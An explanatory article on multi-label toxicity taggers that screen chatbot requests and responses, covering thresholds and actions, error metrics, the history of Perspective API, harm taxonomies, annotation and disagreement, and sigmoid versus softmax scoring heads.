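# Multi-label toxicity taggers for chatbot responses, and how they are retrained from production failures

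## What does a multi-label tagger do, and where does it sit in a chatbot?

A multi-label toxicity tagger is a program that scores a piece of text separately for each of several harms, such as hate, self-harm or fraud. Companies that run chatbots use taggers to check what their chatbots write, and often what users ask for. Each named harm is a label. A text may have several labels or none, and the full list of labels, with their written definitions, is the taxonomy. A tagger only produces scores, so an operator adds thresholds (the scores at or above which a label counts as flagged) and chooses what happens after a flag. The tagger, thresholds and actions together make up a filter.

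The word "toxicity" comes from the comment sections of websites, where early taggers flagged rudeness and abuse. Chatbot operators worry about other harms too. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a tagger with 14 labels, several of which cover these other harms, such as chemical weapons and fraud. Iris is a guard model, which means its developers, at the AI company Reflection, adapted a language model to judge whether requests and responses are harmful.

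### From response to action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a note to push under a neighbour's door, and the chatbot, instead of refusing, writes one that abuses the neighbour's nationality and warns of a fire. Before the note reaches the screen, the application passes it to the tagger, ideally with the conversation that led up to it. The tagger returns one number between 0 and 1 for each label. In symbols, a tagger with K labels turns a text x into scores s₁(x), …, s_K(x), and the filter flags label k whenever s_k(x) ≥ t_k, where t_k is the threshold for that label. The scores do not compete with each other, so two or more can pass their thresholds at once. With invented numbers, the note might come out like this:

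| Label | Score | Threshold | Flagged? | Action after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.93 | 0.70 | yes | block |
| Threat | 0.81 | 0.50 | yes | block, send to a reviewer |
| Self-harm | 0.03 | 0.30 | no | show a helpline |
| Fraud | 0.02 | 0.60 | no | block |
| Profanity | 0.64 | 0.50 | yes | log only |

The user sees no note, a reviewer sees the threat, and the swearing goes into a log. If no label had passed its threshold, the application would have delivered the response as written.

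Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini models, shows a sample response that scores 0.95 for dangerous content and no more than 0.23 for hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit content. One high score is enough for the filter to block the response and leave its field empty. The score measures how likely the label is to apply, not how severe the content is. Google's *Safety settings* compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, though many people would call the second more severe. Google's cloud service therefore computes a separate severity score, which was only 0.43 for the blocked response.

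An application can also take less blunt actions than blocking. It can discard the draft and have the chatbot write another, or intervene before the chatbot writes a response. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, explains in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can change Claude's response by adding instructions to the standing text that Claude receives with every conversation. Anthropic stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

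OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that scores both the request and the generated response. It tells them to check the results before showing the response to anyone, and to treat scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". This caution is sensible because a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon may have to mention the weapon, which can trigger a flag.

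Many chatbots stream their responses, showing words as the model produces them, which makes it harder to check a response before the user reads it. OpenAI's scores arrive only once the whole response is complete, so a developer who streams must either hold the text back or let users read it before it is scored. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for customers of its Azure cloud service. By default, the service holds back a chunk of text, checks it, and releases it if it passes. In the other mode, the text appears immediately while the filter runs alongside, and Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (some 160 English words) of the offending passage. The application then has to remove text that the user may already have read.

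Some taggers run outside the live conversation. Ovalle and colleagues built Iris for teams that review logs, where a flag can alert a reviewer to a response but cannot block it.

### Why separate labels?

A binary classifier would label the neighbour's note as either harmful or safe. That label could be correct, and it may be all the operator needs if their only action is to block. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the label what to look for.

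A multi-class classifier sorts each text into exactly one of several classes. If the classes are hate, threat and safe, a text that contains both hate and a threat can only get one of those labels. If the classifier picks hate, the people who handle threats never hear about the threat. A multi-label tagger avoids this problem by deciding separately whether each harm is present.

Commercial systems mix these designs. OpenAI uses one overall flag and 13 categories, with separate categories for hate and for hate that also threatens violence. Microsoft's Azure system is multi-label across four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and multi-class within each, where it assigns text one of four severity levels from safe to high.

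The extra labels are useful because the right action depends on the harm. For self-harm, it may be to show a helpline, since a plain block would leave someone in distress with only an error message. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that scans whole conversations on Claude.ai, not just responses, for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide. When it finds them, a banner appears with helplines and other ways to reach a person.

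Threats to other people need a different response. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt others. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so confusing the two labels would have affected whether a user could be referred. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that trained reviewers read flagged activity in context before they dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent.

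For fraud, such as a phishing email, blocking the response is usually enough, with no need to refer the user to a counsellor. Profanity may need no action, and OpenAI's 13 categories do not include it. The right action also depends on the product. For example, a developer writing video game dialogue may want to allow more content that Google's filter rates as dangerous, according to Google. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the models' own behaviour sufficient for most uses, but it always blocks some harms, including content that endangers children.

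### Counting the mistakes

A filter can miss harmful text, and it can flag safe text. A few ratios describe how often it does each. Take 10,000 responses, of which 100 truly have the self-harm label, and a filter that flags 200 of them. The figures are again invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly self-harm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not self-harm | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
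| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that truly has the label: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful: 80 out of 200, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of truly harmful texts that the filter flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that the filter wrongly flags: 120 out of 9,900, or about 1.2%.
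- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 53%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a filter cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

Each label has its own table of this kind, and a filter can do well on hate and badly on fraud. Lowering a threshold moves texts from the "not flagged" column to the "flagged" column, which can raise recall but usually causes more false alarms.

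If the filter is live, the 20 misses and 120 false alarms are production failures, which the operator hopes to use for retraining. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its own system had let through content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless here. The filter in the table gets 98.6% of responses right, and a filter that never flagged anything would get 99%. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on prevalence. If only 10 responses in 10,000 truly concerned self-harm, the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 8 of them and raise about 121 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 40% to around 6%.

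Taggers with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how many harmful requests they catch when false alarms must be kept low, as they must for a team with few reviewers. On the test set that Ovalle and colleagues built, Iris has an F1 of 88.8% on requests and 89.0% on responses, counting an item as flagged when any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, has an F1 of 88.5% on requests. When the researchers allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6%.

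Under the same limit, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses. That is a strong result, but it could still leave people reading many safe responses unnecessarily. If 1% of 10,000 responses were harmful, a filter with that recall and the full 5% false-positive rate would flag 93 harmful responses and 495 safe ones, so fewer than one flag in six would be right. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, since false-positive rates in production may differ from those on the test set.

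### From comment sections to chatbots

Much of this technology is older than ChatGPT. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that scored the toxicity of comments websites sent to it. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also scored severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

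In December 2017 Jigsaw also released a dataset through Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Later work often dates it to 2018. The competition challenged entrants to build a "multi-headed model" that would beat Perspective's own. They had to predict six probabilities for every comment, one per label. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) counts 223,549 comments in the dataset, taken from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles. About 90% of them have no label. The rest break down as follows.

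| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
| Insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| Threat | 689 | 0.3% |

These add up to 49,596 labels on 22,468 comments, or about 2.2 each. Overlap was normal, yet van Aken and colleagues note that the great majority of related research had considered only multi-class problems. The counts are also very uneven, with threats in just 0.3% of comments. Jigsaw published no official definitions of the six labels, which matters for anyone who has to apply them.

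In Tech Brew's 2023 interview *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman recalled that the team developed Perspective with conversations between people in mind, not chatbots. Researchers later used it to test language models. They gave the models sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic completions, then scored the completions with Perspective. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all used this test.

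Perspective was a poor fit for the long answers that chatbots now write, most obviously because of its length limit. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of any text, or roughly 80 words, and its published documentation didn't mention this. It would therefore leave four-fifths of a 400-word answer unscored. Van Aken and colleagues found that other models of the period had particular trouble with comments of more than 50 words, a length at which a chatbot answer is still short. The influence of the early words on the classification could fade as the comment went on.

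Perspective also scored each text in isolation. "Yes, that amount would be enough" is harmless in answer to a question about flour but alarming in answer to one about pills, and a tagger given only the reply cannot distinguish the two cases. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a kind of bad behaviour in a discussion, so a score for rudeness would miss a chatbot's polite explanation of how to empty a stranger's bank account.

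The score itself is also hard to use. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike real traffic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such texts are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that most classifiers of the time also scored text without its context, and that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its closed competitors did.

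Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no direct help with migration. Researchers will lose a shared standard for comparing taggers, although it was not a stable one because Jigsaw sometimes changed the underlying model without notice. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare later taggers with a fixed set of scores.

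Whatever replaces it will need regular retraining, because slurs, coded language, chatbots and operators' policies keep changing. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a continuing loop for the company's own moderation model. The loop combines real-world data stripped of identifying details, expert labelling, synthetic examples and active learning, in which people use the current model to help choose which texts to label next.

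## Which harms get a label, and who decides whether a response has one?

Before anyone trains a tagger, the people who write its taxonomy decide which harms it can flag. Other people, or increasingly language models, then read example responses and decide which labels apply to each. The tagger learns from these decisions, including any mistakes.

### Two taxonomies

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the five top categories of the taxonomy that OpenAI drew up in 2022 for its moderation model. Three of the categories have subcategories, as well as cases that annotators should treat as harmless.

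| Top category | Harmful subcategories | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | S3: involves minors; S2: depicts acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextual material, such as sex education |
| Hate (H) | H2: threatens or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mentions of a group's identity; H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
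| Violence (V) | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions of violence in context |
| Self-harm (SH) | none | none |
| Harassment (HR) | none | none |

The model scores eight labels: the five top categories plus S3, H2 and V2. It doesn't score the harmless cases separately; they are defined to help annotators label consistently. Without the V0 rule, for example, two careful annotators could easily label a history lesson about a massacre differently, because it is full of violence.

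Iris Content Guard's 14 labels, from November 2026, cover a much wider range of harms. Three concern weapons (biological, chemical, and radiological or nuclear) and four concern crime (cyber offences, fraud, sex-related crimes, and other illegal activities). Iris also has labels for privacy violations, self-harm, non-sexual harm to children, and coercive control, which means isolating, monitoring or threatening someone to keep them in an abusive situation. Hate speech and harassment share a label, and violence and adult sexual content have one each.

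The wording changed too. OpenAI's definitions mostly concern what a text depicts or supports, while Iris's mostly concern what it would help someone do. Instructions for making a nerve agent, written without threats or graphic detail, have no obvious place in the 2022 list, but Iris has a label for them. The change makes sense for chatbots because they can give users working instructions.

The longer list still has gaps. Iris's definition of hate and harassment covers attacks on protected groups, so repeated insults aimed at one classmate for reasons unrelated to a protected group don't clearly fit any category. OpenAI's harassment category would cover them.

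More labels also mean more overlap. When Ovalle and colleagues limited false alarms to 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 86.5% of the harmful requests in the sexual-content category, but only 74.0% if the sexual-content score itself had to pass the threshold. The equivalent figures for responses were 98.1% and 94.2%. The researchers attribute such gaps to overlap with neighbouring labels, in this case sex crimes. The difference matters to an operator who sends each label to a different team of reviewers, but not to one who blocks everything harmful.

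### How fine should the labels be?

Severity levels divide a single harm into degrees. Markov and colleagues argue for them because a call to kill all members of a group and a claim that its members are dishonest are both hate, but can have different repercussions. An operator may want to ban the user who wrote the first and only block the text of the second.

The written rules can be very detailed. Hive's *Text Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial tagger of online messages, describes levels from 0 to 3 for sexual content, hate and violence. "I will do X", where X is serious violence, is level 3, "I want to do X" is level 2, and an obvious joke is level 1. A non-sexual use of "naked", such as feeling naked without your headphones, is level 0. Labels such as spam have only levels 0 and 3, and there a 3 means only that spam is present, so sorting all messages by level would put adverts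 alongside death threats.

Companies with detailed rules can still label the same text differently. Hive puts a message that criticises a slur at level 2 if it repeats the slur. Under OpenAI's H0.b rule, quoting hate speech to comment on it counts as harmless. Hive's tagger could therefore flag a chatbot response that explains why a word is offensive while OpenAI's does not, even if both work as designed.

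It is unclear whether finer labels make annotators more consistent. Markov and colleagues say that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement, but give no figures. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found a lot of disagreement between two such labels, "hateful" and "offensive". They studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts in which three people marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, the annotators disagreed on 950 posts. For 405 of those (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. A single "harmful" label would have removed that disagreement, but it would also have lost the distinction between the two. Subcategories may reduce disagreement when the dividing line is concrete, such as a call for violence, and increase it when the line is a matter of degree.

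### Each tagger does best on its own definitions

Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Jigsaw's Perspective. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. They run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An asterisk marks a label that the researchers could only roughly match to one of the tagger's.

| Test set | Label | Perspective | OpenAI |
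|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Sexual | 0.871* | 0.970 |
| | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| | Harassment | 0.390* | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw's | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930* |
| | Obscene | 0.950 | 0.835* |
| | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614* |
| | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |

OpenAI's model outperformed Perspective on every label in OpenAI's taxonomy that both could score. Perspective did better on all of Jigsaw's labels except identity hate, even though the training data for OpenAI's model included other comments from the Jigsaw dataset. Some labels matched only roughly. For example, the comparison used Perspective's "threat" as the match for OpenAI's "violence", although "threat" doesn't cover graphic violence.

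Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the texts differed too. Jigsaw's were Wikipedia comments, and OpenAI's were web pages and model-written samples, so neither set measures performance on real chatbot responses. OpenAI's model beat Perspective at detecting hate in two outside datasets it wasn't trained on, which suggests that good performance can carry over to new data when the definitions are similar.

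Ovalle and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested Iris on ten public benchmarks. They had two language models check every item against Iris's policy, and removed those where both rejected the original label. In OpenAI's public test set, which they treated as requests, this removed 132 of the 522 items labeled harmful, because both models judged them harmless under Iris's policy. Across all the benchmarks, removing such conflicts raised Iris's average F1 from 81.6% to 94.1% on requests and from 82.0% to 93.3% on responses. Some of that rise may reflect the loss of difficult cases.

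### Why a response needs its own label

The response needs its own label because the chatbot may refuse a harmful request, and a refusal is safe even if it has to name the weapon the user asked about. Labeling only the request and assuming the response is equally harmful would take less work, but it would mark these refusals as harmful.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) measures how often harm in a request carries over to the response. Trained annotators working for Microsoft wrote 1,250 requests covering four harm categories and four severity levels. The researchers sent each request to gpt-4 or gpt-5.1 with content filters turned off, and annotators labelled every request and response independently.

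| Category | Harmful requests | Harmful responses to those requests | Harmful responses to other requests | All harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 329 | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Self-harm | 106 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Sexual | 189 | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| Violence | 230 | 19 | 14 | 33 |

Copying the hate label from request to response would have been wrong in 305 of 329 cases. Sexual content carried over most often, in about a quarter of cases. Severe harm was rare in the responses. Only two of the 37 hateful responses reached medium severity and none reached high, so there would have been no examples for training a separate label for severe hate.

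A safe request can also get a harmful response. Of the 141 responses that were harmful in at least one category, 32 answered requests that were safe in all four. An operator who checked only the responses to harmful requests would have read 854 responses, found 109 harmful ones and missed the other 32.

Most of the 32 were mild, and some are debatable. In one, the user stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe, and the chatbot agreed and described how it crushed fingers. The annotators rated this response as medium violence, but under OpenAI's V0 rule it would arguably be harmless history. Hu and colleagues also remark that the hateful responses tended to be refutations or counter-speech that engaged with the hateful framing, which the H0.b rule might exempt. Even the fall from 329 to 24 therefore depends on the taxonomy. Because annotators wrote the requests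 to fill out the categories, the counts don't measure how common these harms are in real traffic.

Responses are also harder than requests to judge automatically. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 Microsoft's public definitions and asked it to grade the same texts. Its F1 for telling harmful text from safe text was 86.6% on requests and 31.2% on responses. Part of that drop occurred because harm was much rarer among the responses, and precision falls with prevalence. But recall also fell, from 91.7% to 47.9%, which lower prevalence doesn't by itself explain. The typical response was about ten times as long as the typical request. Of the model's 329 errors on responses, 143 were flags on safe text that merely used alarming words, as refusals and crisis advice often do, and another 155 involved educational, historical or fictional framing.

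Some labels depend on the conversation as well as the response. Iris's privacy label covers sensitive personal identifiers only if the user didn't supply them, so a response that includes a home address may be harmful or harmless depending on who mentioned it first.

### How people label, and how others check them

OpenAI's annotators came from outside vendors and worked from written instructions. Markov and colleagues found that when the instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement and labelled inconsistently. OpenAI therefore held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous cases and cases where its own auditors disagreed with the annotators. It then revised the instructions, adding sharper definitions and more examples.

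Annotators can settle many hard cases by discussing them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 31 posts from a random sample of the social network Bluesky. They resolved 21 by discussion, refining their guidelines as they went, and a third person decided the other ten. Across the whole dataset, most disputes concerned rude, intolerant or threatening posts. Calibration had a more modest aim for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text. Annotators practised applying the same criteria, including when to treat a case as undecidable, but nobody pressed them to agree on truly ambiguous cases.

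OpenAI's auditors drew 20 items to recheck for each category. Ten were items that annotators had labelled harmful, which the auditors checked for false alarms. The other ten were items that the current model scored above 50%, which could reveal harm that annotators had missed. Auditors would learn little from rechecking random items, because nearly all of them are safe.

Suppose the auditors confirm eight of the ten self-harm labels. Among the ten high-scoring items, they find nine real cases, of which annotators had labelled six. If the two groups don't overlap, the annotators have 14 correct labels, two false alarms and three misses, so their F1 is 28 ÷ 33, or about 85%. A low F1 in one category shows that annotators need retraining on it. The method misses harmful items that both the annotators and the model overlook, because those items never enter the sample.

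OpenAI also used its models to find wrong labels. It periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. OpenAI then listed the items where the model's prediction contradicted the existing label. Auditors checked a random sample of the list, and if more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, annotators relabelled the whole list. This method works well for scattered errors but is less likely to find a mistake that annotators make consistently, because both models will have learned it.

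In all of this the auditor's verdict counts as the truth. Annotators apply the policy, but the company decides what it means.

### Juries of language models

People are slow and expensive, so Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of language models label 60,361 records for Iris. The jury judged requests and responses separately and named the categories that a harmful item violated, which left some labels unrecorded. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three people on 88% of 2,574 requests and 83% of 4,274 responses.

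People don't agree perfectly either. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers images as well as text, two annotators gave the same initial label to 85.5% of 27,819 items. This is only a loose comparison with the jury, because the annotators chose among four options (allow, warn, review or refuse) and each label came from one person, without a majority vote to smooth out individual slips. Still, it suggests that the jury differs from people roughly as much as people differ from each other.

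An overall agreement rate doesn't show what kinds of errors a language model makes, and those errors can be mostly of one kind. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic YouTube comments that native speakers had labelled for sexism. It flagged too much gender-related content as sexist, such as religious advice on modesty, even when given the annotators' definition. Smaller models trained on the comments had fairly similar overall scores but tended to miss implicit sexism.

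Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five older models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses, which is a good reason not to rely on a single model.

A panel of three language models, different from those in the training jury, labelled the responses in Iris's test set by majority vote. Iris's F1 on responses therefore measures agreement with other models, not with people. If the panel and the training jury make the same mistake, Iris learns it and is scored as correct for repeating it.

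### Average the disagreement away, or keep it?

Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may have different values. They analysed 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters consistently marked safe responses as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. These raters had judged the whole exchange instead of only the response, and clearer instructions should fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful statement. The policy was unclear about whether that was good enough, so it needed rewriting.

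When annotators disagree, the usual practice is to take a majority vote, whatever the cause of the disagreement. A vote cancels out careless errors and produces the single decision a filter needs to either block a response or let it through. An operator can also reasonably argue that annotators should apply its policy rather than their own.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue against averaging raters' scores. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. Responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed.

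Much of the disagreement came from experts consistently applying different standards. On whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues point out that an average of the two scores matches neither expert's view.

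The operator could still decide whether it wants the reminder and write that into the policy. The study is also small, it used graded scales rather than yes-or-no harm labels, and this kind of statistic comes out low when the rated items are all much alike. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the study's measure of reliability from 0.27 for one psychiatrist alone to 0.53, though that is still only fair.

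The alternative is to train on every vote. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, a "soft label" sets the target at 0.67 instead of 1. A model can also predict each annotator's label separately. Muhumuza and colleagues tried both methods on HateXplain. A model trained on majority votes correctly classified 80% of the posts that annotators agreed on and 58% of those they disagreed on. Soft labels made no significant difference, and predicting individual annotators' labels lowered accuracy on the contested posts to 55%. But on posts that split annotators between hateful and offensive, that last model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-vote model.

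These accuracy figures are slightly unfair to soft labels, because a model is scored as wrong whenever it sides with the minority of annotators. When Bazaid and Zubiaga also compared predictions with the full spread of votes, soft labels matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones.

Both experiments used social media posts, so they are weak evidence about chatbot responses, but they suggest that keeping the votes won't make a tagger much more accurate. An operator also can't count on such a tagger to pick out contested cases for human review, because neither soft labels nor individual predictions did this reliably in Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests. The stored votes are more useful to whoever maintains the policy because, unlike a majority label, they show which rules annotators read differently.

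## How can one model score several harms at once?

OpenAI's tagger and Iris process the text once with a large model, then use a small scoring unit for each label. A developer could instead train a separate model for each harm, but running 14 models on every response would take about 14 times as much computation as running one.

### From text to scores

The large model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer updates every token's list using the tokens before it. After the final layer, the last token's list can reflect the whole text. Engineers call this list the hidden vector, h.

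A scoring unit, or head, reduces the hidden vector to one number. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For label k, the raw score is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

s_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_k))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. Large positive raw scores approach 1, and large negative ones approach 0.

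Training requires a measure of how wrong each score is, and the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. If y_k is 1 when the label applies and 0 when it doesn't, the loss for that label is

L_k = −[y_k ln s_k + (1 − y_k) ln(1 − s_k)]

Each label's loss is close to 0 when its score is close to the true value, and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong value. The loss for the text is the sum of the losses for all the labels.

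Suppose a response insults an ethnic group and calls for an attack on its members, but contains nothing sexual. With invented raw scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Label | True value | Raw score | Sigmoid score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Violence | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Sexual | 0 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The total is about 1.15, mostly from violence, which the model scored too low. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is s_k − y_k, which is −0.12 for hate, −0.62 for violence and 0.05 for sexual content. A negative slope means that raising the raw score would reduce the loss, so training pushes the violence score up about five times as hard as the hate score and pushes the sexual content score down slightly.

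### Why softmax suppresses the second harm

Multi-class classifiers usually replace the sigmoid with a function called softmax, which divides a total of 1 among the labels:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

This works well when exactly one label can be true, but badly for a response that is both hateful and violent, because one label's score can only rise if another's falls. The table below applies both functions to three sets of raw scores, each in the order hate, violence, sexual.

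| Raw scores | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, −0.5, −3.0 | 0.88, 0.38, 0.05 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.01 |
| 2.0, 2.0, −3.0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| −3.0, −3.0, −3.0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

In the top row, softmax lowers the violence score to 0.08. In the middle row, the raw score for violence has risen to match the one for hate, so the softmax score for hate drops from 0.92 to 0.50, although the response is just as hateful. A filter with a hate threshold of 0.70 would miss this response. The text in the bottom row is harmless, but its softmax scores still have to add up to 1, so the developer would need to add a "safe" class to take up most of that total.

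Training makes the problem worse. If annotators have to label this response only as hate, violence counts as a wrong answer and training lowers the violence score.

### What to do with harms that occur together

Binary relevance treats each label as its own yes-or-no question. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a typical baseline in multi-label research. In its strict form, each label has a separate classifier. A tagger with one shared transformer is a looser version, because features that help detect hate may also help detect violence, and the two scores can rise together.

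However, each head computes its score without using the other heads' scores, so the scores can contradict each other. In OpenAI's taxonomy, threatening hate (H2) is a kind of hate, but a model can still give a response 0.6 for H2 and 0.4 for hate as a whole. An operator can fix this with a simple rule, such as raising the broader score to match the narrower one.

A label powerset instead treats every combination of labels as its own class. Three labels produce eight classes, from "none" to "all three". Softmax is appropriate because exactly one combination applies to each response. The model can learn directly that hate and violence often occur together, and a developer can recover a score for hate by adding the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

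The number of classes in a powerset doubles with each new label, so OpenAI's eight labels would need 256 classes and Iris's 14 would need 16,384. Iris's 60,361 jury-labelled records would provide fewer than four examples per class on average. *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) points out that a powerset also can't predict a combination that never appeared in the training data. This is a serious weakness in a filter that has to deal with new kinds of harmful responses.

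Classifier chains are a compromise that keeps one classifier per label but puts them in order, so each classifier receives the earlier answers along with the text. Suppose hate comes before violence in the chain, and the violence classifier gives our example response 0.60 if the hate classifier flags it and 0.10 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.50, the filter catches both harms if the hate classifier flags the response and misses both if it doesn't. Read and colleagues discuss this problem as error propagation.

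A more careful method weights both possibilities by their probability. With a hate score of 0.88, the violence score is 0.88 × 0.60 + 0.12 × 0.10, or about 0.54. But each extra label doubles the number of paths through the chain, so checking every path soon becomes impractical.

The order of the labels matters too. Six labels can go in 720 orders, and 14 in about 87 billion. One remedy is to train several chains in random orders and combine their predictions, but this multiplies the work. Chains also need complete labels. *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* (2017) explains that each classifier trains on the true values of the earlier labels. The Iris jury left many of those values unrecorded, so a chain trained on its data would have gaps in its inputs.

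Chains can still be worth the trouble, because Read and colleagues report that chains often beat independent classifiers, even when researchers judge each label separately. One explanation is that an earlier label acts as a useful extra feature, much like a hidden layer in a neural network. This implies that chains help less when the underlying classifier is already powerful, as Read and colleagues also say. Chains may therefore add less to a large transformer, which is a very powerful classifier.

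According to *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024), modelling the links between labels can only help if the labels are conditionally dependent, meaning that knowing one label helps you predict another even after you have read the text. It isn't enough that hate and violence often appear together, since the text may already make both clear.

When text is ambiguous, however, independent heads lose information. In the response "burn them all out", for example, "them" might be equally likely to mean wasps or a family of immigrants. Hate and violence should each score 0.5, but either both labels apply or neither does. Independent heads can produce the two correct scores but can't represent that link. A filter that compares each score with its own threshold doesn't need that information, so binary relevance is a sensible default for filters, and both OpenAI and Reflection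 chose a version of it.

### OpenAI's eight heads

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI built their tagger from a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text. They replaced the model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with eight heads, one for each label.

Each head is a small neural network that converts the hidden vector into 256 intermediate numbers and combines those into one raw score. If the hidden vector had 1,000 entries, a head would have about 256,000 weights and all eight would have about 2 million, far fewer than the transformer has. OpenAI trained the model for up to three passes through the data and randomly switched off 10% of the values inside the heads, a standard way to discourage a network from memorising its examples.

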